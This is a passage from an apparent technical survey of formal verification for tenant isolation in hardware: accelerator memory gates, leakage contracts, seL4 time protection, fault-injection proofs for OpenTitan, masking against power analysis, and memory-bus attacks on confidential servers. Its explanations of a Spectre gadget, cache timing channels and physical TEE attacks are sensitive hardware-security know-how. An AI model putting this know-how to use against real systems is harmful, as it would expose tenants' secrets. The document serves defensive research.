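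The module had no way to check who sent a request, because a request's 50 bits contain only its type (2 bits), address (16 bits) and data (32 bits). Hasan and colleagues limit their conclusion to this module, because the surrounding chip may block untrusted senders first. They used simulation and proved nothing about longer runs or other modules. Still, their result shows that a proof about NVDLA's settings would need to assume that only trusted parts of the chip can reach this module. The memory gate depends on the same assumption until firmware sets the lock.

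Chattopadhyay, Lonsing and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Hardware Accelerator Verification using A-QED with Functional Decomposition*, tried to check NVDLA as a whole. Their method needs almost no specification. If the accelerator receives the same input twice in a sequence of operations, it should give the same output both times:

$\mathrm{in}_i = \mathrm{in}_j \Rightarrow \mathrm{out}_i = \mathrm{out}_j$

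This check finds many bugs, including ones where data left over from an earlier operation changes a later result. It misses circuits that always give the same wrong answer, so the researchers checked for those separately against a specification.

Bounded model checking of the undivided accelerator produced no result in 12 hours, so the researchers divided it into 89 parts. They completed a simple version of the consistency check on all 46 parts that process several inputs at a time, and a stronger version on 21 of those. Across the 109 versions of various accelerators in the whole study, their method found every bug that conventional simulation had found. The NVDLA work took about one person-month, compared with nine for the conventional approach.

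However, the researchers first translated NVDLA by hand from its circuit description into sequential C code. The C code runs operations one after another, whereas the circuit runs many at the same time, so an error in which two overlapping operations mix up their data could disappear in the translation. Translating to C was a sensible choice for finding calculation bugs, but such overlaps are among the first things to check when verifying that tenants are isolated.

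Published checks of open GPU circuits include both testing and proofs about individual blocks. According to *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification and Functional-Coverage Closure Methodology for an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026), a tool called FuzzGPU generated programs for two open GPUs, compared the simulated circuits with instruction-level simulators, and found 20 previously unknown bugs. *Design-Space Exploration of Post-Quantum Cryptography Acceleration on an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026) reports proofs by $k$-induction for blocks added to an open GPU. For one encryption block, the proofs show that it never enters an invalid state or uses an out-of-range index, but the paper stresses that they don't show that the block's results are correct.

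*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) concerns proofs about GPU programs rather than circuits. The programs are written in PTX, the instruction language NVIDIA publishes for its GPUs. Such a proof takes the meaning of each instruction as given, so it assumes that the circuit and NVIDIA's translation software implement that meaning correctly.

### Treating accelerator commands as instructions

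Processor designers can check a circuit one instruction at a time because a manual specifies what each instruction does. Accelerators often lack such a manual. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) propose writing one in a form that solvers can use, which they describe in *Instruction-Level Abstraction (ILA)*. An ILA treats each command that software can send to the accelerator as an instruction. For each command $i$, it gives a condition for when the command runs and a function $N_i$ from the old state to the new one. The state includes only what software can see or rely on, such as settings and memory, and not temporary registers.

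For the memory gate, one command is "write `hi`". Its function changes `hi` if `lock` is 0 and otherwise changes nothing. The engineer then chooses a relation $R$ between ILA states $a$ and circuit states $c$, and proves for each command that

$R(a,c) \wedge c \xrightarrow{\,i\,} c' \Rightarrow R(N_i(a),c')$

where $c'$ is the circuit's state when the command finishes, perhaps many clock cycles later. This is the refinement condition from seL4, with one proof for each command. If all these proofs succeed, engineers can prove that `hi` stays fixed using the small ILA instead of the whole circuit.

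The ILA doesn't model how long a command takes, so the proof doesn't cover leaks through timing. The proof also doesn't cover leaks through a debug port that the ILA leaves out.

Huang and colleagues completed proofs for several small accelerators. Comparing an ILA for an image-blurring accelerator with its RTL took about 3 hours. The proof for a machine-learning accelerator took about 7 hours. For that proof, they replaced some functions, such as the sigmoid, with an unknown function $f$, and relied only on equal inputs to $f$ giving equal outputs. This lets engineers separate arithmetic from control, because the control proof holds whatever $f$ computes and someone else can prove the arithmetic later.

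The Rocket processor's interrupts were proved to work correctly, but the proof for ordinary instructions could not be completed, possibly because forty cycles are too few for an instruction that waits for memory. The attempt still found an instruction that set a status bit to 0 when the specification required 1.

Writing the ILA or a similar specification by hand is slow and error-prone. Gao and colleagues extract specifications from the RTL automatically. They compared their result for Gemmini with a handwritten specification, which assumed that three data-loading units share settings. Each unit has its own settings in the circuit, so the handwritten specification gives wrong results for some valid programs. Gao and colleagues' tool still needs tests for some features they did not prove, such as pooling and longer sequences of data movement.

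Extraction is useful for anyone proving software against the accelerator, but it can't show that the accelerator is correct, because a specification extracted from a faulty circuit contains the same fault. If Gao and colleagues' tool were applied to the gate with the 8-bit sum, the extracted specification would also allow the tenant to reach address 240.

*Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) uses ILAs to check the next level up, where a compiler replaces part of an AI program with a few accelerator commands. Its tool, Bolt, proves that the commands compute the same thing as the code they replace. For one layer of a neural network on the speech accelerator FlexASR, the last command alone starts 27 loops inside the hardware. Bounded model checking can't work through them all, and IC3 can't handle the large buffers.

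Bolt avoids this by matching each compute loop in the hardware with a loop in the program, so that the solver can compare one iteration at a time. A person has to help match the loops and describe how the hardware arranges the data. The solver handles products of unknown numbers poorly, so the sizes must be fixed, and each proof covers only those sizes. The result applies to the real circuit only if a separate proof connects the ILA to the RTL.

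### From blocks to a whole accelerator

The proof about the memory gate says that the gate makes the right decision about every request it receives. To turn this into a theorem about a tenant's data, engineers would have to prove several facts about the rest of the chip:

- Every route to memory goes through a gate, including the routes that copy engines, debug ports and the small firmware processors use.
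- Each request carries the number of the tenant that really sent it.
- Only the right firmware can change the gate's settings, and it sets the lock before the tenant's first request.
- Nothing carries data from one tenant to another after it has left memory, for example in a cache or a leftover register.

These facts can depend on each other. Suppose the gate protects the table that a labelling unit uses to mark requests, while the gate itself relies on those labels. Let $A_t$ mean that the gate works correctly at step $t$, and $B_t$ that the labels are correct. Engineers can avoid circular reasoning if they show that both hold at the start and that

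$A_t \wedge B_t \Rightarrow A_{t+1}$ and $A_t \wedge B_t \Rightarrow B_{t+1}$

Each block then depends only on what the other did in the previous step. The argument fails if the two blocks depend on each other within the same clock cycle, which can happen when signals pass directly between them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that finding the right properties for each block can be very hard. Each property must be true of its own block and strong enough to help verify the neighbouring block.

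ILAs make this easier by giving each block a smaller description, but they don't yet solve it. Huang and colleagues' method treats an accelerator as carrying out one command after another, and they left systems with several accelerators and processors running at once to future work. A data-centre GPU has many units sharing memory at the same time, and its tenants could interfere with each other through that sharing.

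None of the proofs described here covers the circuit of a commercial data-centre GPU or a Google TPU. The closest work is a model of NVIDIA's tensor cores that Valpey and colleagues inferred from tests. NVIDIA and Google may well have proved properties of individual blocks internally, as Intel and Arm did.

A theorem about a whole accelerator is therefore a long way off, and most customers don't need one. A theorem that covers only the separation of tenants is more realistic. It could treat every arithmetic unit as an unknown function, which would remove the multipliers, the hardest circuits for solvers to handle. Engineers would still need the RTL for the gates, the labels, the copy engines, the caches and the configuration network. For GPUs like the H100, NVIDIA would have to do the work itself or give someone else access to the RTL.

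## Adversaries who measure time

seL4's confidentiality theorem rules out leaks through the registers and memory in its model, but the model has no clock. It takes the effect of each machine instruction from the instruction set architecture (ISA), the definition of what every instruction does to registers and memory. The ISA deliberately leaves out timing, so designers can build faster chips without breaking old programs. As Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, explains, a load from memory can take a few clock cycles if the data is in a cache (a small, fast memory near the processor core) and hundreds if it isn't.

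Differences in how long memory reads take can reveal a secret. Suppose tenants S and T take turns on one core. S fills part of the cache with its own data, and on its next turn, it times a read of that data. A slow read means that T used the same part of the cache and pushed S's data out. If T chose its address using a secret key, S learns something about the key. S read only its own memory, so the kernel enforced every rule correctly. Branch predictors, which record how recent branches went, can carry information in a similar way.

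A programmer could find the leak in the boot loader's tag check by reading the source code. A cache leak also depends on the processor, so the same program may be safe on one chip and unsafe on another.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Processors guess which way a branch will go and start on the instructions after it before they know whether the guess is right. If it is wrong, the processor undoes the changes to registers and memory, but the cache keeps whatever those instructions loaded. The Spectre attacks of January 2018 exploited this. Here is a simplified version of one:

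```
if i < size:
    y = A[i]
    z = B[64 * y]
```

Suppose array `A` has 16 one-byte entries, and a secret byte sits in memory where `A[1000]` would be. The attacker calls this code many times with small values of `i`, so the processor starts to predict that the check will succeed. Then the attacker calls it with `i = 1000`. The processor predicts wrongly, reads the secret into `y`, and loads part of `B` into the cache before it detects the error. If the cache works in blocks of 64 bytes, each value of `y` loads a different block. An attacker who can also read `B` then times one read from each of the 256 blocks, and the one fast read reveals the secret.

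Meltdown, disclosed at the same time, let programs read kernel memory they had no permission to access. When a program tried to read this memory, affected processors passed the value to the next instructions before acting on the failed permission check. Those instructions could leave a trace of the value in the cache in the same way.

A proof that the program never reads past the end of `A` is still true on such a processor, because according to the ISA the read never happens. *Core slicing* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2023) describes a related attack, Foreshadow, that exposed the entire memory of Intel's SGX enclaves and the key that signs their attestation reports.

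### What a leakage contract requires

A leakage contract adds to the ISA a list of what an attacker might learn from each kind of instruction, such as the address of a load or the divisor in a division. Stepping through a program and recording these values gives a contract trace.

Let $\sigma$ be the starting contents of registers and memory, including the program, and let $L(\sigma)$ be the contract trace. Let $\mu$ be the starting state of the caches, predictors and other hidden parts, and let $A(\sigma,\mu)$ be what the attacker measures on the real circuit, cycle by cycle. The circuit satisfies the contract if, for all $\sigma$, $\sigma'$ and $\mu$,

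$L(\sigma) = L(\sigma') \Rightarrow A(\sigma,\mu) = A(\sigma',\mu)$

If two runs look the same under the contract, they must also look the same to the attacker. Both runs start with the same $\mu$, because differences in the initial cache contents could change the timing regardless of what the program did.

Suppose a program uses a secret index $s$ to read one byte from a 64-byte array at address 0, and the cache loads memory in 32-byte blocks. Indexes 0 to 31 load the first block, and indexes 32 to 63 load the second. The attacker then times a read from address 0. The table compares $s=5$ with $s=40$ under two possible contracts.

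| Contract | Traces | Attacker's reads | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads reveal nothing | Both empty | Fast for 5, slow for 40 | The processor violates the contract |
| Loads reveal their address | 5 and 40 | Fast for 5, slow for 40 | The contract allows this leak, so the program is unsafe |

Under the contract that reveals addresses, the programmer can repair the lookup by reading all 64 entries and using arithmetic to keep the right one. The trace is then 0, 1, 2, ..., 63 for every $s$, so any processor that satisfies the contract must give the attacker the same measurements. This assumes the contract doesn't list the arithmetic as revealing its inputs.

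The contract overstates the leak in some cases. For $s=5$ and $s=6$, the addresses differ but are in the same block, so this attacker can't tell them apart. A tighter contract could reveal only the block number, $\lfloor \mathrm{address}/32 \rfloor$. It would accept more programs, but a later chip with 16-byte blocks would violate it.

Contracts divide the work between programmers and chip designers. Programmers prove that a program's contract trace doesn't depend on its secrets, and designers prove that the circuit satisfies the contract for every program. Together, the two proofs imply that the attacker's measurements don't depend on the secrets either.

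Spectre violated the contract that many cryptographers had implicitly relied on, which assumed that a program revealed only its branches, its memory addresses, and the inputs to a few instructions with variable timing. With an out-of-bounds index such as `i = 1000`, the ISA execution ends at the bounds check, so the contract trace contains nothing about the secret. But the processor can guess wrongly and continue past the check, which makes the attacker's measurements depend on the secret. Designers can either change the processor until it satisfies the contract or weaken the contract to include addresses from wrong guesses, in which case programmers have to keep secrets out of those addresses too.

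Preventing wrong guesses would not stop every leak. *InSpectre* (2019) found that a program can follow the usual rules and still leak in a model of a processor that executes instructions out of order but never speculates. Whether it leaks can depend on how the processor splits a conditional move instruction into smaller internal steps.

### Proving that a circuit satisfies a contract

The contract condition compares two runs on the ISA and two on the circuit, so a direct check needs four machines. LeaVe, a tool that Wang and colleagues presented in *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (2023), needs only the two copies of the circuit because it derives the contract trace from the instructions the circuit completes. This is valid only if the processor executes instructions correctly, which must be proved separately. Such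 proofs now extend to complex designs, and *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) reports the first one for a multiprocessor of this kind.

LeaVe looks for an invariant that relates the two copies. It starts with many candidate conditions, such as "this register is equal in both copies", and repeatedly discards any that a step can break, until no step can break those that remain. If the remaining conditions imply that the attacker's measurements are equal, the proof is complete for runs of any length. Otherwise an engineer may have to supply more conditions.

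An older method, unique program execution checking, also uses two copies of the circuit. The copies start out identical except for the secret data in memory, and a solver checks whether that difference can affect an attacker's program within a few clock cycles. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) explains that the starting state is symbolic, so it covers every possible history of the circuit. A short check can therefore be enough, but it can raise false alarms, as induction can.

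The original study, *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (2018), tested this on variants of the Rocket processor, which executes instructions in order. When the secret was already in the cache, the tool raised alerts about 23 registers, which the engineers had to analyse. It detected all the vulnerabilities in the study and showed that the original design's memory-protection unit didn't follow the ISA.

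Most recent work targets out-of-order processors, especially BOOM, an open RISC-V design. These studies address different questions, which partly explains why their times differ enormously.

| Method | Processor | What the tool checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeaVe | DarkRISCV, Sodor-2, Ibex | A leakage contract | Proved |
| Unique program execution checking, inductive version | BOOM | An instruction's data doesn't affect its timing | 5 seconds each for the integer and floating-point parts |
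| Contract Shadow Logic | Sodor-2, a simple out-of-order core, Ridecore, BOOM | Contracts for secure speculation | Proofs took 151 minutes to 45 hours; none for Ridecore or BOOM |
| VeloCT | BOOM | A set of instructions is safe to use on secrets | Proved |
| Dong and colleagues' model checking | MegaBOOM | Secure speculation | Reported as verified |

The 5-second results come from *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023). They cover 46,958 bits of state, but only for basic arithmetic and multiplication. The study found that the timing of branches, divisions and square roots does depend on their data. It did not examine memory accesses.

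Secure speculation is much harder to prove, because the tool has to follow instructions that the processor later discards. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) found leaks in BOOM, but proof time grew exponentially with the size of the reorder buffer, which holds instructions in progress. Commercial processors can have hundreds of instructions in progress at once.

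VeloCT avoids part of this problem by identifying which instructions programs can safely use on secret data. According to *Scalable Verification With Applications to Hardware Security*, it was the first tool to scale this kind of proof to BOOM. Reineke objects that it rules out all branches and memory accesses, even those that use only public data, and that few useful programs can do without them. *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (2026) tests the same property with random programs and, like earlier studies, examines the core without a model of memory.

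The largest out-of-order core proved so far seems to be MegaBOOM, the biggest of BOOM's four usual configurations. In *Interplay of Efficient Model Checking and Secure Processor Design*, Dong, Wang and colleagues say they are the first to verify secure speculation on it by model checking. They credit a new abstraction and the separation of security from functional correctness.

The tool LeaSyn, from *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025), derives the contract from the processor. It builds a contract that explains the leaks it finds in tests, then uses LeaVe to prove that the contract covers every leak. *A Deductive System for Contract Satisfaction Proofs* (2026) instead gives rules for writing contract proofs by hand and applies them to a simple model of out-of-order execution, which is much further from a real chip than RTL is.

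None of these methods yet handles a complex commercial processor. Reineke wrote in October 2026 that this would need better algorithms, and suspects that even the manufacturers can't apply the current ones to their own designs. Arm and Intel offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever their data, but these modes don't rule out timing differences caused by speculation. Outsiders can test a closed processor by looking for two runs that have equal contract traces but different measurements. One tool, Revizor, has found previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors this way.

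### Time protection on seL4

A kernel can also limit what tenants learn from timing, whatever programs they run. seL4's developers call this time protection. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, describes three measures for tenants who take turns on a core:

- The kernel partitions the larger cache outside the core, so that tenants never push out each other's data.
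- When it switches tenants, it flushes the small caches and other hidden state inside the core by overwriting them with fixed content.
- It then waits until a fixed time before it starts the next tenant.

The wait is necessary because the duration of the flush can leak information too. Suppose a flush takes between 3 and 20 microseconds, depending on how much data the last tenant changed. If the next tenant started immediately after the flush, it could work out that amount from its starting time. The kernel therefore always waits until the full 20 microseconds have passed before starting the next tenant.

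All this requires hardware that provides a way to reset every hidden part of the core that affects timing, a way to partition whatever the kernel can't reset, and a known upper limit on how long a flush takes. A predictor that the flush misses would leave a channel open even with a perfect kernel. The developers implemented time protection on Arm and x86 processors in 2019, and later on a RISC-V processor with hardware support for it.

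To prove that the kernel does its part, they have to consider which addresses it touches. Even a kernel that never copies T's data to S could reveal something by reading a memory location in S's part of the cache while it works for T. If $TA_d$ is the set of addresses touched while tenant $d$ runs and $M_d$ is the tenant's own memory, the proof needs

$TA_d \subseteq M_d$

The team originally planned to record touched addresses in seL4's abstract specification and check them at each step. This broke more than 685 steps in the existing proofs, in addition to those the team had already repaired. Refinement was a further problem, because the C code touches addresses that the specification doesn't mention. For example, a specification can treat a group of objects as a set, while the code has to follow pointers through memory to find them.

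The team has since switched to an invariant that the kernel's references to objects never point outside a fixed set of permitted addresses. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the proof of this invariant for the abstract specification was still in progress, and the proof for the C code was to follow. seL4 therefore has a formal definition of time protection and a working implementation, but no finished proof that the kernel provides time protection.

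The planned theorem covers tenants who don't communicate at all. One-way communication is harder to protect. Suppose S may send data to T through a shared page of memory, but T must reveal nothing to S. When T reads the page, it may push some of S's data out of the cache, and S can detect this by timing its next reads. Copying the data between separate pages avoids the problem but is slow, and reserving part of the cache for shared pages wastes space. The team also tried clearing the cache by loading other data into it, but this still leaked information. They are now using a RISC-V chip that can flush one partition of its outer cache at a time and adding the necessary wait.

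### Giving each tenant its own cores

Flushing only helps when tenants take turns on the same core. If each tenant has its own cores, tenants don't share predictors or inner caches, so a proof that tenants are separated can leave those parts out. Zhou and colleagues found that Amazon and Microsoft already allocate whole cores to nearly all rented virtual machines. The main exceptions are cheap "burstable" machines, which use the processor only occasionally.

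This protects a tenant from its neighbours but not from a hostile hypervisor. Even in confidential virtual machines, the hypervisor can interrupt the tenant at any time and run its own code on the same core. By interrupting often enough, it can step through protected code one instruction at a time. It can also observe page faults, which show roughly what memory the tenant is using.

Zhou and colleagues therefore propose core slicing, which removes the hypervisor from the tenant's cores. A manager on a separate core assigns each tenant a slice of the machine's cores, memory and devices. Registers that lock after setup keep the tenant's cores within that slice, much like the locked memory gate in an accelerator. The researchers wanted the trusted part to be small enough to verify formally. They built a RISC-V prototype that isolates several copies of Linux, and an x86 prototype for measuring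 speed that doesn't enforce the isolation.

Tenants on separate cores can still share an outer cache and the connection to main memory. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that core slicing doesn't stop attacks between cores, such as CrossTalk, but argue that it removes the largest and most serious group of known channels. A proof for a sliced machine would require modeling far less hardware than one for a shared core, but it would still need a contract for the parts that tenants share.

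### Timing channels on shared GPUs

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature lets tenants use a GPU at the same time by dividing it into partitions, each with its own share of memory and cache. In 2023 Zhenkai Zhang and colleagues found that the partitions still shared the last level of the translation lookaside buffer, and used it to send data from one partition to another. This method requires cooperating programs in both partitions, so it mainly helps an attacker who already has code running in the victim's partition and wants to get data out.

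Information can also leak between separate GPUs. Also in 2023, Sankha Baran Dutta and colleagues showed that a program on one GPU in an NVIDIA DGX-1 server could time its reads from another GPU's cache over the direct link between them. The researchers could tell from these times which application the other GPU was running. Both studies used GPUs older than the H100, so the details may not apply to current servers.

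The leakage contracts and tools described above are all for CPUs, and it is unclear whether anyone has written a contract for a GPU. NVIDIA's PTX language would be a natural starting point, but the contract would have to account for both the circuit and the NVIDIA software that translates PTX into machine code. Outsiders also lack the RTL, so they could test a GPU against a contract but not prove that it complies.

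To separate tenants, it may be enough to prove the simpler property that nothing one tenant does changes the timing in another tenant's partition. This avoids listing what each instruction reveals, but the model must include everything the partitions share. If it left out the translation buffer that Zhang and colleagues used, the proof could succeed with the channel still open.

Renting out whole GPUs, and clearing all their hidden state between tenants, avoids most of the problem. The operator can still measure when encrypted data crosses the bus and how much. If the length of a transfer depends on the tenant's prompt, encryption alone won't hide that length.

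## Adversaries with physical access

In addition to measuring timing, an operator who can open a server can use the right equipment to disturb a chip while it runs, measure its power use, or attach a device to its wires. A foundry can also alter a chip before anyone buys it.

### Proofs that survive faults

In a fault attack, a voltage pulse, laser or similar disturbance makes a chip compute something wrong at a useful moment. A fault model lists the faults an attacker can cause, each consisting of a gate, a clock cycle and an effect, such as flipping the gate's output. If $M$ is the set of all such faults, the theorem to prove is

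$\forall F \subseteq M:\ |F| \le k \wedge \text{no alert} \Rightarrow \mathrm{out}_F = \mathrm{out}$

The theorem is that, for any $k$ or fewer faults the attacker chooses, the chip either raises an alert or gives the same outputs as it would without faults. The theorem allows for alerts because most protected chips detect errors instead of preventing them. They compute something twice and shut down if the results differ.

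The number of cases grows very quickly with $k$. If each gate can fail in one way, a circuit with 10,000 gates that runs for 100 cycles has $10^6$ possible single faults, about $5 \times 10^{11}$ pairs, and about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ triples. *InjectV* (2026) calls an exhaustive search on physical devices intractable for this reason.

*SYNFI* (Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues, 2022) checked parts of the OpenTitan root of trust. The tool makes two copies of a circuit from its gate list and changes the function of one or more gates in one copy to model a fault. A solver then looks for inputs that make the outputs differ without raising an alert. In OpenTitan's unprotected encryption block, a single fault could change the counter that determines the number of encryption rounds, or release an unfinished result to software.

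The researchers added protection, including three copies of the state machine that controls the block, and checked whether faults could still release a result early.

| Simultaneous faults | Cases | Successful attacks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 573 | None | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 170,982 | None | 1 hour |
| 3 | 35,222,293 | 0.02% of cases | 38 hours on a 72-core server |

The last run checked about 256 cases per second. At that rate, checking the pairs in the 10,000-gate example would take about 60 years. Each of these results also covers only one setting of the circuit, here with the round counter at 2.

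SYNFI works on the gate list because synthesis can remove protection that the RTL contains. One OpenTitan signal, which triggers a flash memory erase before the chip enters a debug state, encodes "on" as 1001 and "off" as 0110. Changing one into the other should take four faults. But the first and last bits are always equal, and so are the middle two, so the synthesis program stored each pair in a single register, and two faults were enough. An ordinary equivalence check would have missed this, because the synthesized circuit behaves the same as the RTL when there are no faults. The designers fixed it by instructing the program not to change those registers.

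### A proof for a whole processor

Checking a fixed number of cycles works poorly for a processor, because a wrong value can sit unused in a register for any length of time. Tollec, Hadžić and colleagues (2024), in *Fault-Resistant Partitioning of Secure CPUs for System Co-Verification against Faults*, solved this with an invariant. They divide the processor's registers into groups and compare a faulty run with a fault-free one. Let $D_t$ be the number of groups that differ at cycle $t$, and $f_t$ the number of new faults in that cycle. As long as there is no alert and the total number of faults is at most $k$, the proof needs

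$D_{t+1} \le D_t + f_t$

and correct outputs whenever $D_t + f_t \le k$. By induction, $k$ faults can never corrupt more than $k$ groups undetected, so the outputs stay correct however long the processor runs and whatever program it executes.

OpenTitan's Ibex processor has two copies of its core that do the same work two cycles apart, and a circuit that compares their outputs. For $k=1$, each core can be one group. A fault may corrupt everything in the main core, but it can't spread to the second core, so the comparison detects any wrong output.

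The tool finds the groups automatically by starting with every register in its own group and merging groups whenever the solver finds a fault that spreads between them. Grouping the registers and running the final check took about 25 hours for the two cores and their comparison circuit, which have 116,561 places where a fault could land. Tollec and colleagues proved that the circuit detects every single bit-flip, assuming that the comparison is switched on at the start. Their first attempt failed because one register bit can switch the comparison off, and OpenTitan has since strengthened the protection of that bit. The proof also excludes the processor's sleep mode.

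The researchers found 172 places in the two cores' shared set of working registers where a single fault could go undetected. A fault in the logic that selects a register can deliver the wrong register's contents to both cores. The cores then agree, and the error-detecting code is valid because the value really was stored in a register.

Whether an attacker can exploit the weakness in OpenTitan's register-selection logic depends on the software. In 122,048 simulated attacks on OpenTitan's firmware signature check, none made the chip accept bad firmware, because the software has its own checks. But single faults bypassed six of the eight versions of the PIN check from the FISSC collection, including the most heavily protected one. In one attack, the fault replaced the address of the user's PIN or the stored PIN, so the program compared a PIN with itself. Repeating the comparison doesn't help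 because it succeeds every time. Tollec and colleagues repaired the register-selection logic, proved that the new version detects every single bit-flip, and contributed it to OpenTitan.

One disturbance of the chip can still cause several faults in the model. According to *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020), attackers can influence how many bits they corrupt by adjusting the disturbance's intensity. Even a very precise attack can do this, because one gate may drive several bits. Nasahl and colleagues found a gate in OpenTitan that drives three bits of a counter, so disturbing it changes all three. Engineers therefore have to estimate from experiments how many gates a real pulse affects before they can choose $k$. lowRISC, the non-profit company that manages OpenTitan, uses both tools but considers analysis before manufacture insufficient, so its partners also test the finished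 chips.

### Secrets split into random shares

An attacker can also leave the circuit undisturbed and measure its power use, which depends on the data it processes. Designers protect keys from this with masking, which splits each secret into random shares. To hide a bit $x$ from an attacker who can read one wire, the circuit generates a random bit $r$ and stores $r$ and $x \oplus r$. The stored pair is $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$ if $x=0$, and $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$ if $x=1$. Each wire equals 1 with probability $1/2$ regardless of $x$, but the two together reveal $x$.

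When a secret bit is split into $d+1$ shares using $d$ random bits, any $d$ shares reveal nothing about the secret. A circuit is $d$-probing secure if any $d$ of its wires, including those that carry intermediate results, also reveal nothing about the secret.

Those intermediate results are easy to get wrong. Suppose the circuit has to compute $ab$ from the shares $a = a_0 \oplus a_1$ and $b = b_0 \oplus b_1$. The product is

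$ab = a_0b_0 \oplus a_0b_1 \oplus a_1b_0 \oplus a_1b_1$

If one output share contains the first two terms, it equals $a_0b$. This is always 0 when $b=0$ but is 1 half the time when $b=1$, so one probe reveals something about $b$. The designer can prevent this with a fresh random bit $r$:

$c_0 = a_0b_0 \oplus (a_0b_1 \oplus r), \qquad c_1 = a_1b_1 \oplus (a_1b_0 \oplus r)$

The two copies of $r$ cancel in $c_0 \oplus c_1$, and no single wire reveals $a$ or $b$. If a synthesis program reorders the operations and computes $(a_0b_0 \oplus a_0b_1) \oplus r$, the output is the same, but one wire again carries $a_0b$. OpenTitan's designers mark such operations in the RTL to stop the program from reordering them.

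Signals in a real circuit also arrive at slightly different times. If $r$ arrives late, the wire for $c_0$ can briefly carry $a_0b$ even when the gates are in the right order. Engineers cover these glitches with an extended probing model. *Controller Datapath Aware Verification of Masked Hardware Generated via High Level Synthesis* (2026) explains that a probe in this model reveals every signal that feeds the wire, back to the last register. A probe on $c_0$ then reveals both $b_0$ and $b_1$, so the proof fails. The designer can fix this by storing $a_0b_0$ and $a_0b_1 \oplus r$ in registers before combining them. The probe then reveals only those two stored values, and $r$ hides the second one.

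Overwriting a register can leak too. If $x \oplus r$ replaces $r$ in the same register, the bit flips exactly when $x=1$, and flipping it uses power. A model can cover this by letting each probe read two successive values. Neighbouring wires can also affect each other electrically, so the power used by one share may depend on the share next to it. A probe could include the neighbouring wires, but to identify them the engineer would need the chip's layout, which the gate list doesn't contain.

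*Formal Verification of Probing Security via Conditional Independence* (2026) cites several errors in hand-written proofs of masking as a reason for machine checking. OpenTitan's developers use CocoAlma, a tool that checks a gate list for places where shares combine, taking glitches into account. lowRISC reports that tests on the first production chips helped validate this method. CocoAlma can't check whether the random-bit generator is good enough. Outside researchers analysing OpenTitan's encryption block with a different tool pointed out a possible weakness in its generator, which the developers replaced before manufacture.

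People can also disagree about whether a leak matters. Adams Bridge, the post-quantum cryptography accelerator used with newer versions of Caliptra, has places where shares combine in suspicious ways. *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware* (2026) reports that researchers found such places independently by measuring power and by reading the source, while the vendor describes some of them as intentional trade-offs.

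The security of masked software also depends on the processor, which may combine two shares that the program keeps separate. One method surveyed in *aLEAKator* (2025) checks the program against a contract for the processor, similar to a leakage contract for timing. The method supports only the Ibex processor and does not cover memories.

All these theorems assume an attacker who reads individual wires, but a power meter takes a noisy measurement of the whole chip. An attacker can combine many measurements to learn about several shares at once. More shares and more noise make this harder, and engineers have to test the finished chip to find out how much harder.

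### Attacks on the memory of confidential servers

Reading wires inside a chip takes laboratory equipment, but the wires between a server's processor and its memory are much easier to reach. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the data on these wires. Since late 2024, researchers have defeated this protection several times with cheap hardware.

| Attack | Disclosed | Equipment cost | Protection defeated |
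|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Late 2024 | $10 | AMD's confidential virtual machines |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | About $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory |

The BadRAM and Battering RAM costs come from SecurityWeek, the WireTap cost from Keysight (2025) and the TEE.fail cost from The Hacker News (2025). TEE.fail matters most for new servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack extends WireTap to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6, while the two earlier attacks on Intel hardware applied to third-generation Xeons.

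The TEE.fail researchers extracted secret keys from protected machines, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that passed at Intel's highest trust level. Anyone with an attestation signing key can make an unprotected machine look genuine, so a tenant may be at risk even if nobody has touched the machine they are using.

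The attack also affected GPU attestation. According to The Hacker News, the researchers used the extracted keys to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without its protection. The keys came from the host processor, not the GPU. A tenant needs trustworthy attestation reports from both, because a genuine GPU report is little help if the operator can read the virtual machine that sends the GPU its data.

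Keysight attributes WireTap and Battering RAM to memory encryption that lacks integrity and freshness. Integrity means that the processor detects altered data, and freshness means that it detects old data that someone has put back. TEE.fail exploits a related weakness: the encryption is deterministic. If $E_K(a,m)$ is the encrypted form of data $m$ at address $a$, then

$m = m' \Rightarrow E_K(a,m) = E_K(a,m')$

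so someone who records the memory traffic can tell when the same data returns to the same address. A noninterference proof that let the adversary observe these wires would fail, because secrets affect which patterns repeat.

AMD's reply, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. According to the forum post, Intel takes the same position, and a microcode update can't repair the encryption hardware. AMD's reply accurately describes the design, since its technical paper on SEV-SNP lists the exclusion. But KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, describes these technologies as designed to shield data even from the cloud provider. A provider has physical access to its own servers, so a tenant who distrusts the provider needs protection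 against the adversary that the threat model excludes.

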